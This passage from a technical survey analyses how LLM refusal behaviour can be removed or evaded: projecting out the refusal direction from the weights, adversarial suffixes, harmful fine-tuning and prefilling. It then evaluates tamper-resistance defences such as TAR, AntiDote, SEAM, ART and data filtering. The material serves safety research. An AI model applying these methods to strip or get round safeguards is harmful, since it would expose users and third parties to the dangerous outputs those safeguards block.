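$$x - r(r\cdot x) = Px, \qquad P = I - rr^\top.$$

Write $e$ for the token's embedding, $W_k$ for each matrix that writes to the residual stream and $y_k$ for that matrix's input. Since the stream is a sum of these contributions,

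$$Px = P\Big(e + \sum_k W_ky_k\Big) = Pe + \sum_k (PW_k)\,y_k.$$

The right-hand side is the residual stream of a model whose embeddings and writing matrices already include the factor $P$. Any biases that write to the stream must include it too. The first layer receives the same input in both versions, so it computes the same $y_k$, and the same reasoning applies to every later layer. For example, if $r$ points along the second axis, setting the second entry of every activation to zero has the same effect as setting the second row of every writing matrix to zero, because nothing then writes to that entry.

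The change to each matrix is

$$PW_k - W_k = -r\,(W_k^\top r)^\top,$$

which has rank one. Unlike a token patch, it is correct for every token, because $P$ doesn't depend on the token. The identity does require the matrices to write directly to the stream. In the Gemma design that rescales the MLP's output entry by entry before adding it, the rescaling can bring the direction back.

Arditi and colleagues measured how often the edited models complied with 159 harmful requests, with and without the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places at the start of the context:

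| Model | Original, with system prompt (%) | Edited, with system prompt (%) | Edited, without system prompt (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |

Llama-2's system prompt, unlike Qwen's, tells the model to avoid harmful content. The edited Llama models could evidently still follow that instruction, so the prompt made up for much of what the edit had removed. This offers little protection for an open-weight model, since anyone who can edit the weights can also delete the system prompt.

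The edit did little other damage. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8% on a broad test of knowledge, down from 79.9%, although scores on a test of common misconceptions fell consistently across models. Editing a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than five dollars.

### A suffix that suppresses the same direction

An adversarial suffix is a string of text, often meaningless to people, that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. Arditi and colleagues took a suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B and added it to 128 requests that the model normally refused. This weakened the refusal direction in the activations at the last token, just before the model answers, to about the level seen with harmless requests. Random suffixes of the same length left the direction strong.

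The suffix worked by redirecting the eight attention heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the harmful instruction, but with the suffix present they attended mostly to the suffix. A string of text can therefore weaken the same internal signal that a weight edit removes.

The two interventions still differ in scope. The weight edit removes the direction at every layer and token, for any request, whereas the suffix reduced it at the position where the researchers measured it, and only while the suffix was in the context. The researchers tested one suffix on one small model, so the finding shows that text can suppress the direction, but not how often jailbreaks work this way.

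### Whether refusal needs more than one direction

Later studies found that the single direction is a simplification. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models for cones, which are sets of directions formed by adding a few basis directions in non-negative amounts. It found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controlled refusal.

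In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech and of questions that lacked essential information or assumed that the model had a body. The directions were clearly different, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering Gemma 2 9B along any of them made it refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and at least 93% of harmless ones. The choice of direction mostly affected the wording. For example, when steered along a direction computed from questions about its body, the model stressed in its refusals that it wasn't human.

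Removing directions had less uniform effects. In Gemma, removing a direction computed from a single category eliminated at most 14.1% of refusals across all categories, while removing one computed from a mixture of all 11 eliminated 81.1%. Removing the mixed direction eliminated 69.5% in Llama 3 8B and 87.1% in Qwen 7B. Joad and colleagues also write that removing a safety-derived direction made safety refusals collapse but left many other refusals. This is hard to reconcile with their own finding that removing the core safety direction in Gemma eliminated 1.8% of refusals.

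None of this makes refusal much harder to remove. The mixed direction is still a single direction, and removing all five dimensions of a cone would take only a rank-five change to each matrix. The 13 to 31% of refusals that survived may depend on further directions or on non-linear structure. Methods that look only for linear directions can't distinguish between the two.

### The rank of the whole update

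A behaviour can depend on one direction even when the training that produced it changed the weights in many directions. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning or preference training. Training left between 68.5% and 96% of the parameters effectively unchanged, but in the four models whose update matrices they checked for rank, the average rank was more than 99% of the maximum. These models had been trained for many purposes besides safety.

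Rank counts every direction equally, however small the change along it. A more useful description comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as

$$\Delta W = \sigma_1u_1v_1^\top + \sigma_2u_2v_2^\top + \cdots,$$

where the $u_i$ are at right angles to each other, as are the $v_i$, and the sizes $\sigma_i$ decrease. An update can have full rank and still owe nearly all its effect on refusals to the first few terms. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, found this in a version of Llama-2-7B that they had trained for safety on 65,600 preference examples. Keeping only the six largest terms of each matrix's update was enough to bring the attack success rate within one percentage point of the fully trained model's.

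*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) also shows that training can change the weights in more directions than it needs to. The researchers trained reasoning models to refuse harmful requests. Full fine-tuning of a 14-billion-parameter model produced updates with a stable rank of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values $\sigma_i^2$ divided by the largest, $\sigma_1^2$, so small singular values hardly count. A rank-one LoRA adapter on the MLPs made the model about as safe, with less damage to its mathematics, science and programming. The researchers did not test whether the adapter's refusals hold up against jailbreaks.

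In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for directions that serve only safety in five Llama and Qwen models and found none. They fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the largest directions of the original safety update. Keeping these directions improved mathematical skill more than keeping random ones did, but it also made the models trained on harmful answers more harmful. When the researchers removed the same directions from an update from training on a mixture of both kinds of data, mathematical skill and harmfulness both fell.

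This is compatible with the result from Perin and colleagues, because a few directions can be enough for refusal and also matter for other things. It is mainly a problem for defenders, who want to block harmful changes to a model while still allowing useful ones. Perin and colleagues instead reinforced the six directions by making the safety update larger along them. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the attack success rate was 9%, compared with 63% without the reinforcement. But in one test on a model with less safety training, the reinforcement raised the success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%.

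### Strengthening the refusal direction

A defender can also use a rank-one edit to add to the refusal direction. In *Turning the Spell Around*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) call this rank-one safety injection. They change every matrix that writes to the residual stream to

$$W' = W + \alpha\,s\,\bar w^\top,$$

where $s$ is the refusal direction, $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. For an input $y$, this adds $\alpha(\bar w\cdot y)\,s$ to the output. The number $\bar w \cdot y$ is the average of the entries of $Wy$, which can be negative, and the edit then pushes the model away from refusing. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee more refusals, and the case for it rests on how it performs.

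It performed well on the nine safety-trained models tested. Yi-6B refused 99.5% of harmful requests, up from 81.3%. On a collection of jailbreak prompts, the attack success rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 90.7% to 36.7%. Most benchmark scores barely changed, although the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, answered only 91.4% of harmless requests, down from 98.6%.

The injection gives no protection against someone who removes the same direction from the weights. Since $Ps = 0$ when $P$ removes $s$,

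$$P(W + \alpha\,s\,\bar w^\top) = PW.$$

The result is exactly the matrix the attacker would have obtained without the injection. The method is therefore useful for hosted models, whose users can only send prompts, and for open-weight models whose users do not want to disable the refusals.

### Restoring refusals with one example

Refusals can also be surprisingly easy to restore after harmful fine-tuning. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, fine-tuned models on 100 harmful answers and then trained them for ten passes on a single refusal, in reply to a question about getting past security checks. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful test requests:

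| Model | Original (%) | After harmful fine-tuning (%) | After training on one refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 16.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 10.0 |

All three models ended up slightly safer than they had started, though only Llama reached zero. The repair barely affected what the models had learned from useful fine-tuning data. It also worked on GPT-4.1, where fine-tuning on harmless database queries had raised the attack success rate from 0 to 12.4%. That repair used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't accept fewer.

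An optimisation procedure had selected the refusal from 256 candidates, and the choice mattered. In Llama-2 7B, general refusals like this one reduced the success rate from 95.2% to at most 0.3%, while a refusal about malware reduced it only to 16.4%.

Zhang and colleagues explain the repair by the low rank of the safety gradient, which is the weight change that would most quickly make the refusal more likely. In four open-weight models, the 20 largest singular values accounted for 86 to 95% of its energy, measured as the sum of their squares. Some of this concentration is to be expected from any short text. If a matrix receives input $h_t$ at token $t$, and $\delta_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output there, then the gradient for the matrix is

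$$\sum_t \delta_t h_t^\top.$$

This is one outer product per token, so the rank can't exceed the number of tokens, whatever the text is about.

The gradient from one refusal points in much the same directions as the average gradient over the whole set of safety examples, which is better evidence for their explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 across models and examples. Even this overlap may not be specific to safety, since Ponkshe and colleagues found that updates from mathematics and from safety training overlapped strongly. But a direct test supports the explanation. When Zhang and colleagues changed the weights only along the gradient's 20 largest directions, the models became about as safe as they had been before the harmful training.

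A company that sells fine-tuning could add this step after each customer's training run. The customer could undo it only with another run, after which the company could repair the model again. But someone who downloads a model to remove its refusals has no reason to restore them, as Perin and colleagues point out about repair methods in general.

### From low rank to fragility

Low rank makes safety training easy to remove for someone who has the weights. They need to find only a few directions, and a change confined to those directions can leave the model's other abilities largely intact. This mainly helps attackers who don't have the pretrained weights. An attacker who does have them can subtract a full-rank update as easily as a rank-one update, or simply use the pretrained model, so a high rank would give little protection in that case.

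For someone who can only write prompts, the update stays in place, and the task is to avoid triggering it. Suppose $\Delta W = ba^\top$, so that an input $z$ adds $(a\cdot z)\,b$ to the output and a large value leads to a refusal. A prompt that changes the input by $d$ removes the addition if

$$a\cdot d = -\,a\cdot z.$$

This is a single condition on a vector with thousands of entries, whereas an update of rank $r$ would impose $r$ conditions. A low-rank update therefore leaves a prompt more room to evade it. But $d$ has to come from actual text, and the model must still be able to understand the harmful request in that text. If every wording of the request makes $a\cdot z$ large, no prompt can satisfy the condition, even though some vectors do.

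We can't tell from the rank of the update which of these cases applies. The suffix for Qwen 1.8B shows that text can sometimes suppress the refusal signal. Rank-one safety injection can make a model considerably harder to jailbreak, even though anyone with the weights can remove it.

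## Training methods meant to resist tampering, and how they fared

Someone who has a model's weights can usually undo its safety training by changing them slightly. Several research groups have tried to prevent this by simulating such attacks during training, so that harmful behaviour is hard to restore afterwards. They can simulate only a few of the possible attacks, and most of the dispute is about how well the defences work against the rest.

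### Training against simulated fine-tuning

Tamirisa and colleagues call their method Tampering Attack Resistance, or TAR. In their main experiments, they wanted Llama-3-8B-Instruct to lose its knowledge of biological, chemical or cyber weapons. They first trained the model to produce random-looking activations on texts about the subject. That safeguard worked until someone fine-tuned the model, so they followed it with 750 rounds of this procedure:

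1. Choose a simulated attack and fine-tune a temporary copy of the model with it for 64 steps.
2. At several points along the run, measure how much the attacked copy has recovered, and calculate which weight change would reduce the recovery.
3. Calculate a second weight change that keeps the unattacked model useful on harmless text.
4. Apply both changes to the original weights and discard the attacked copy.

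Written as an objective, this is

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim A_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after attack $a$, $L_{\text{TR}}$ is the loss that measures recovery, and $L_{\text{retain}}$ penalises errors and changed activations on harmless text. Differentiating the first term exactly would mean tracing the effect of every weight through all 64 steps of the attack. TAR instead treats the attack as adding a fixed amount, $a(\theta) = \theta + \Delta$, and uses the gradient at the attacked weights as if it were the gradient at the original ones. This ignores the fact that a different starting point would have sent the attack along a different path.

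The choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$ greatly affected the results. An attacker tries to lower the model's prediction error on hazardous text, so Tamirisa and colleagues tried training for a high error after the attack. The error rose sharply during the first few steps of the attack and then fell again. They got better results by training the attacked copy to spread its predictions evenly over the whole vocabulary. Uniform predictions over 128,256 tokens give an error of $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$ on any text, and this training kept the error high throughout the attack.

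For biology, the training set $A_{\text{train}}$ contained six attacks, one for each combination of three text selections and two learning rates (the size of each training step). All six changed every weight in the model and used the same optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes.

### What TAR protects

The original model scored 70.5% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and the TAR model scored 28.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues then attacked the TAR model in 26 ways, each with 500 steps of fine-tuning. Its average score afterwards was 35.2%, while models with four other safeguards averaged between 61% and 66%. TAR also reduced the model's score on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

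Eighteen of the 26 attacks left the score at 30% or below, and the other eight raised it to between 43% and 68%. Those eight all differed from the simulated attacks in their optimiser, learning rate, learning-rate schedule or use of LoRA adapters, although some attacks that differed in similar ways failed. The two LoRA attacks reached 62% and 68%, almost undoing the safeguard. TAR trains only against points along a few simulated runs, and LoRA changes the weights along a different path. A model that resisted every weight change would also resist LoRA, because an adapter is a change to the full weights.

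An earlier version of TAR failed against attacks that combined harmless text with biology text. When the researchers added such an attack to $A_{\text{train}}$, the score after these attacks fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. They present this as evidence that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them. It also shows how much the protection depends on anticipating the attack.

TAR defends only the weights, but the rank-one theorem implies that a broad enough defence of the weights would also work against prompts. Suppose no weight change below a certain size could make the model's next word part of a harmful answer, whatever text came before it. A jailbreak whose token patches all stayed below that size would then fail too, because the model with the jailbreak gives the same next-word probabilities as a patched model without it. TAR does not guarantee this, because it reduces the harm from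 particular training runs, while a jailbreak corresponds to a new set of patches for every token.

The version of TAR for refusals made the Llama model safer after fine-tuning attacks but less safe before them. After five fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against the original. Before any tampering, they succeeded 31.4% of the time against the TAR model and only 14.7% against the original. Applying this defence would therefore have made a hosted model less safe if the public could only send it prompts.

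### Reruns that broke the defence

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) repeated three of the original 1,000-step attacks five times each, changing only the random order of the training data. In all three settings, the most successful attack run raised the biology score above 60%. Tamirisa and colleagues later found a bug that had made their tests reuse data orders from training. After fixing it, they reported consistent resistance for 500 steps and variable results at 1,000.

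Qi and colleagues also tested RepNoise, a defence by Rosati and colleagues that pushes activations on harmful text towards noise. In some settings, changing the random seed was enough to break it. Fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples also largely restored the model's ability to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning a TAR-trained model on text it was supposed to retain restored much of its knowledge of biological weapons. Since this text shouldn't have taught the models the missing facts, Qi and colleagues infer that neither method had really removed them.

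Qi and colleagues tested the first released TAR model without changing its weights. It scored close to 25% on biology when given the bare questions, but above 45% when they put the same questions in Llama's usual chat format and graded the full written answers. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this weakness to hazardous material in their supposedly harmless training data. Retraining the model fixed it, but Qi and colleagues found that the new model reacted too strongly to harmless biology questions.

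They also looked at why TAR worked when it did. The first steps of an attack produced enormous gradients, which probably moved the weights so far that the attack damaged the model. When they made the early steps gentler, the attack succeeded reliably.

A made-up example with two weights shows how such a defence can work and why it is narrow. Suppose a model's refusal signal is $s = uw$, and an attacker uses gradient descent on $\tfrac12 s^2$ to bring it to zero. Each step changes $u$ by $-\eta sw$ and $w$ by $-\eta su$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The weights $(1, 1)$ and $(100, 0.01)$ both give $s = 1$, but they respond very differently:

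| Starting weights | Attack | Refusal signal afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $u = 1,\; w = 1$ | one step with $\eta = 0.1$ | 0.81 |
| $u = 100,\; w = 0.01$ | one step with $\eta = 0.1$ | about −999 |
| $u = 100,\; w = 0.01$ | one step with $\eta = 0.0001$ | 0 |
| $u = 100,\; w = 0.01$ | set $w$ to zero directly | 0 |

The second pair of weights makes an attack with the larger step fail, but a smaller step removes the signal immediately, and so does an edit that uses no gradient. Both pairs compute the same function, so the rescaling makes no difference to someone who can only write prompts.

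### Attacks generated from the model's own activations

Simulating whole fine-tuning runs is slow, so *AntiDote* (Sanyal, Ray and Mandal, 2026) instead trains a hypernetwork to generate harmful LoRA adapters. When the model processes a harmful request, the hypernetwork takes the activations at a given layer as input and outputs two thin matrices, $V$ and $U$, whose product $VU$ is added to that layer's weights.

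The hypernetwork and the model take turns. First, the researchers hold the model fixed and train the hypernetwork to make it prefer a harmful answer $y_h$ to a safe one $y_s$. Then they hold the hypernetwork fixed and train a LoRA adapter on the model, the defender, to minimise

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\log p_{\text{adv}}(y_s\mid x) - \log p_{\text{adv}}(y_h\mid x)\big)\big],$$

where $p_{\text{adv}}$ gives the model's probabilities with the harmful adapter in place and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. They compute a separate loss for general ability with the harmful adapter removed, so that learning to resist attacks interferes less with learning to be useful.

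Sanyal and colleagues tested ten models by fine-tuning them on data that was 20% harmful. With AntiDote, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 5.9% of harmful requests. The rate was 38.1% after ordinary training, 28.5% with TAR and 8.8% with Booster, which trains a model so that harmful training steps have little effect. AntiDote's rate was lower than Booster's on nine of the ten models, by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points, and slightly higher on the tenth.

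AntiDote defends the weights, but its simulated attacks resemble prompts more than TAR's do. Like a token patch, each attack is a low-rank change computed from the activations that a particular text produces. This gives some reason to hope that the defence also helps against jailbreaks. But the resemblance is incomplete, because the hypernetwork produces one adapter for a whole request, while token patches change from word to word. The hypernetwork may also never learn to produce adapters that act like real jailbreaks.

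Across 52 attacks, including jailbreak prompts and changes to activations and weights, AntiDote kept harmful answers rare in most cases. Booster and TAR did slightly better against prompts that framed a request as hypothetical or buried it among harmless instructions. Sanyal and colleagues say such prompts fool the hypernetwork by producing normal-looking activations, but the hypernetwork only generates attacks during training and doesn't inspect prompts afterwards. A more likely reason is that its training attacks came from the activations of openly harmful requests, so the defender got little training on disguised ones.

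### Perturbing activations to prepare for unknown prompts

Adversarial training normally means finding inputs that make a model misbehave and training it to handle them. This works poorly for failures that nobody has found yet. In latent adversarial training, the developer perturbs the activations instead of searching for inputs. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into earlier layers $f_\theta$ and later layers $g_\theta$ and solve

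$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

For each input $x_i$, an inner search finds a perturbation $\delta_i$ of limited size that makes the model do as badly as possible. Training then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer $y_i$ despite the perturbation. A later version, in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), chooses perturbations of the residual stream that push the model towards a particular harmful answer.

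The method alters activations during training to protect the model against prompts. Casper and colleagues say they aren't defending against someone who can edit activations. They note that real inputs couldn't produce some of the altered activations, but they see this as an advantage because the wider range may include activations caused by prompts that developers haven't thought of.

This reasoning works better than an argument from exact equivalence. If the model behaves well at every point within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a request's normal activations, it also behaves well for any rewording that lands within that distance, whether or not any text reproduces a given perturbation exactly. The same condition covers a constant steering vector no longer than $\varepsilon$ at that layer, and changes to the earlier layers' weights that move the activations by no more than $\varepsilon$. It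 doesn't cover changes to the later layers, because they alter $g_\theta$ itself. The training also can't guarantee that the condition holds, because its search for the worst perturbation is imperfect.

Casper and colleagues compared latent training with ordinary adversarial training by measuring how well each combined accuracy on normal inputs with resistance to new attacks. On this measure, latent training improved an image classifier 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, but a text classifier only 1.1% more. In some settings, both methods made a language model more responsive to a hidden trigger that the researchers had planted in it. Steering can also push activations further than latent training prepared the model for. In tests by Mishra and colleagues, steering overcame the refusals of a similarly trained Llama model.

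### Making harmful fine-tuning backfire

A self-destructing model is meant to lose its general abilities if someone fine-tunes it for harm. One such method, SEAM, compares two gradients, $g_h$ for the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ for the loss on harmless ones. An attacker who takes a small step $-\eta g_h$ changes the loss on harmless answers by about

$$-\eta\,g_b\cdot g_h.$$

SEAM trains the weights to minimize the cosine similarity between two gradients, one for harmful answers and one for the model's other tasks. If the gradients point in opposite directions, each training step towards harmful answers makes the model worse at everything else. SEAM also makes harmful answers less likely in the first place and trains the model to refuse.

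SEAM defends the weights against people who follow the harmful gradient. Writing a prompt takes no gradient step, so the equivalence between prompts and weight changes gives no reason to expect SEAM to help against jailbreak prompts. The token patch for a jailbreak reproduces the jailbreak's effect exactly, without the damage that fine-tuning triggers under SEAM.

### TamperBench and the search for better attacks

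Papers that propose defences usually choose their own attacks. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues instead ran an automatic search over 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, and kept the most harmful result that met their limit on lost ability. The most effective attack was usually a form of jailbreak-tuning, which fine-tunes a model on harmful answers to requests that contain a jailbreak. A version called competing objectives produced the highest harmfulness score on 14 of the 21 models:

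| Attack | Average harmfulness (0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning, competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Harmful fine-tuning of all weights | 0.82 |
| Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, backdoor | 0.79 |
| Harmful fine-tuning in several languages | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning, writing style | 0.76 |

The remaining attacks were weaker. Two fine-tuned the model on harmless data, which still eroded its refusals. The third perturbed the model's activations and had comparatively mild effects on models with seven to eight billion parameters.

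Five of the 21 models were published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences, including TAR and latent adversarial training. TAR reduced the worst-case score most clearly, by 0.12, but before any attack it scored 0.18 on a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences themselves to three base or chat models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the defences, including Booster, left the average score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. Two more defences badly damaged the Llama models' abilities without preventing high harmfulness scores. In an earlier abstract, Hossain and colleagues had named Triplet as a leading defence, but in the published version they conclude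 that no defence withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

These results also bear on AntiDote, which Hossain and colleagues didn't test. In experiments by Sanyal and colleagues, where the models faced a fixed fine-tuning mixture, AntiDote did only slightly better than Booster, the next-best method. But Booster gave almost no protection once the attacker could search for good settings, so AntiDote's narrow lead is weak evidence of how it would do under the same search.

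Another experiment explains some of the earlier good results. The researchers tuned two defences against a weakened LoRA attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, the tuned version of Booster reduced the harmfulness score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full LoRA attack, every defended model still scored at least 0.82. So a defence can work well against a small attack but fail against a larger one that an attacker can easily run.

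TamperBench mostly covers models of up to eight billion parameters, but preliminary tests on models with 32 and 70 billion found them similarly vulnerable. *TamperTest* (2026) measures safety throughout a fine-tuning run instead of only before and after it, which can show whether a defence delays an attack or fails within the first few steps.

### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM are designed for attackers who fine-tune the model. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried two simpler attacks. Abliteration removes the refusal direction from the weights. Prefilling changes only the context. It starts the model's answer with a few cooperative words, which the model treats as its own earlier output and continues.

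On Llama-3.1-8B, abliteration raised the success rate against SEAM from 2% or less to about 70% to 95% on three sets of harmful requests. TAR resisted better, with success rates of roughly 25% to 60%. Prefilling alone had a modest effect on models of this size and a larger one on some smaller models. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, another version of the same study, concludes that these defences remain "shallow", meaning they mainly affect how an answer begins.

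The figures for abliteration count a request as answered if any of 96 variants of the attack worked on it. With one variant chosen in advance, success against SEAM ranged from 8% to 84%, depending on the requests. The evidence on TAR is less clear, because Kuo and colleagues report both 33% and 77% for what they describe as the same test. They also trained their own version of TAR against simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, while Tamirisa and colleagues used 64.

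*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a different set of models: Qwen3.5-9B, a model given safety training from pretraining onwards, and a small Llama model with a self-destructing safeguard. Combining malicious system prompts with prefilling substantially increased harmful answers, as did removing refusal from the internal representations. The study recommends that developers test prompts, representations and weights before releasing a model.

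Abliteration gets past SEAM even though it changes the weights SEAM is supposed to protect. SEAM penalises steps along the harmful gradient, but someone who calculates the refusal direction from activations and deletes it never takes such a step. Fine-tuning could in principle arrive at the same rank-one changes. So even when two interventions have the same effect on the model, as the equivalences show they can, a defence that obstructs one may not obstruct the other.

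### Training against abliteration

Kuo and colleagues propose adding abliteration to the attacks that a model trains against. In each round of abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, they find the layer where removing the refusal direction makes harmful answers most likely. They then train the weights so that harmful answers stay unlikely after the removal, while also training the intact model to keep giving normal answers to harmless requests. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B on one set of harmful requests:

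| Defence | Fine-tuning (%) | Abliteration (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond ordinary safety training | 76.6 | 99.0 |
| SEAM | 73.4 | 98.0 |
| TAR | 50.4 | 83.0 |
| ART | 76.8 | 65.0 |
| SEAM and ART | 73.6 | 78.0 |
| TAR and ART | 43.0 | 67.0 |

ART made abliteration considerably less effective but did nothing against fine-tuning. TAR helped more against fine-tuning, the attack it simulates, but also gave some protection against abliteration. Che and colleagues found that the success rates of different attacks are correlated across models, but the ART result shows that training can improve resistance to one attack and not to another that has the same effect on refusals. Combining TAR with ART gave the best overall result, but two out of three abliteration attempts still succeeded.

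ART can also make a model refuse too much. On a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, it reduced the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, but the model then refused 11% of harmless requests, up from none. Kuo and colleagues doubt that any defence of this kind will be enough while the harmful knowledge remains in the model. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) instead filters that knowledge out of the pretraining data.

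## Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the model

Suppose an attacker wants an eight-digit code from a language model that saw the code during pretraining and later learned to refuse to reveal it. Removing the refusal direction may be enough to get it. If the model never saw the code, removing refusals doesn't help, because the model can only guess, with a one in 100 million chance of being right. The attacker would have to supply the missing $\log_2 10^8$, or about 27, bits through the context, the activations or the weights, which requires already having the code.

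The same reasoning works for longer texts. If a model assigns a text $y$ the probability $P(y)$, it takes about $-\log_2 P(y)$ further bits to make the model produce exactly that text. This number is the model's total prediction error over the tokens of $y$, so researchers can measure it. If leaving a subject out of the training data raises the error by one bit per token, a 6,000-token paper on that subject takes 6,000 more bits to specify. An attacker may need fewer bits, since they need the useful facts but not the exact wording.

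### A rank-one update and a research paper

A rank-one update of a $d \times d$ matrix is specified by about $2d$ numbers. In the 2,880-wide example, that is 5,760 numbers, roughly the number of tokens in a long research paper. At 16 bits per number, the update could encode the whole paper, because a good language model can compress ordinary text to a few bits per token. The update's size therefore doesn't explain why missing knowledge is hard to restore.

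The source of the numbers matters more. To remove refusals, an attacker can compute all 5,760 numbers from the model's own weights and its activations on a list of requests, but to restore a missing paper, they need the paper or someone who knows what it contains.

The update's rank is another obstacle, because a rank-one change responds to only one input direction and so can store roughly one association. If a paper contained 200 unrelated facts and each needed its own input direction, storing them in one matrix would take a rank of about 200, or 1.15 million numbers. A prompt's implicit weight change also has rank one at each token, but it is different for every token, so a paper placed in the context can supply all its facts.

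### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered the data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with text related to biological weapons and some without it. Their filter first checked every training document for key terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with at least two of these terms went to a small classifier the researchers had trained to tell worrying documents from ordinary biology. The keyword check cleared more than 90% of documents, and running the classifier on the rest took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

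The strongest filter removed every document that the keyword check flagged, without using the classifier. These documents made up 8.4% of the pretraining data and 9.4% of the data for a shorter final phase. A weaker version used the classifier in the final phase only, and removed 5.0% of the documents there.

The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers scores 46%, so they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 questions. They also made a harder version, in which the model never sees the options together and the researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to each answer.

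The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version and showed no clear loss of general knowledge. On the multiple-choice version, they showed less of the dangerous knowledge than the unfiltered model, but more than models that had undergone circuit breaking, a kind of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's activations on harmful text.

### Attacks on the filtered models

Filtering worked best against fine-tuning on the 24,453 documents. The researchers ran two attacks that updated all the weights and two that trained LoRA adapters, each for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing defences.

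Ten thousand steps is still a small amount of training. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack costs about $50 in rented computing time and treat it as enough to restore the lost knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect data to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. An attacker who already has suitable documents avoids that cost.

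The filtered models did worse against changes to their activations. O'Brien and colleagues searched for perturbations at five layers that would make a model answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same perturbations on the test. The attack was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice version but failed on the harder one. The answers to 32 four-option questions hold only 64 bits, too few to contain the answers to hundreds of other questions. Either the models had kept some of the knowledge, or the perturbations made them better at guessing from the options. The researchers suspect better guessing, which would fit the attack's failure on the harder version.

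Filtering also seems to work only for knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues examined another group's models, which had been trained on data with toxic and other harmful text filtered out. These models did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could still make them misbehave. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise facts. An attacker needs very few bits to specify such behavior.

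### Unlearning after training

Removing knowledge from a trained model is called unlearning. Exact unlearning would give the same model as training without the unwanted data, and usually requires retraining. Most methods only approximate this by fine-tuning, and several experiments suggest that they hide knowledge more than they remove it.

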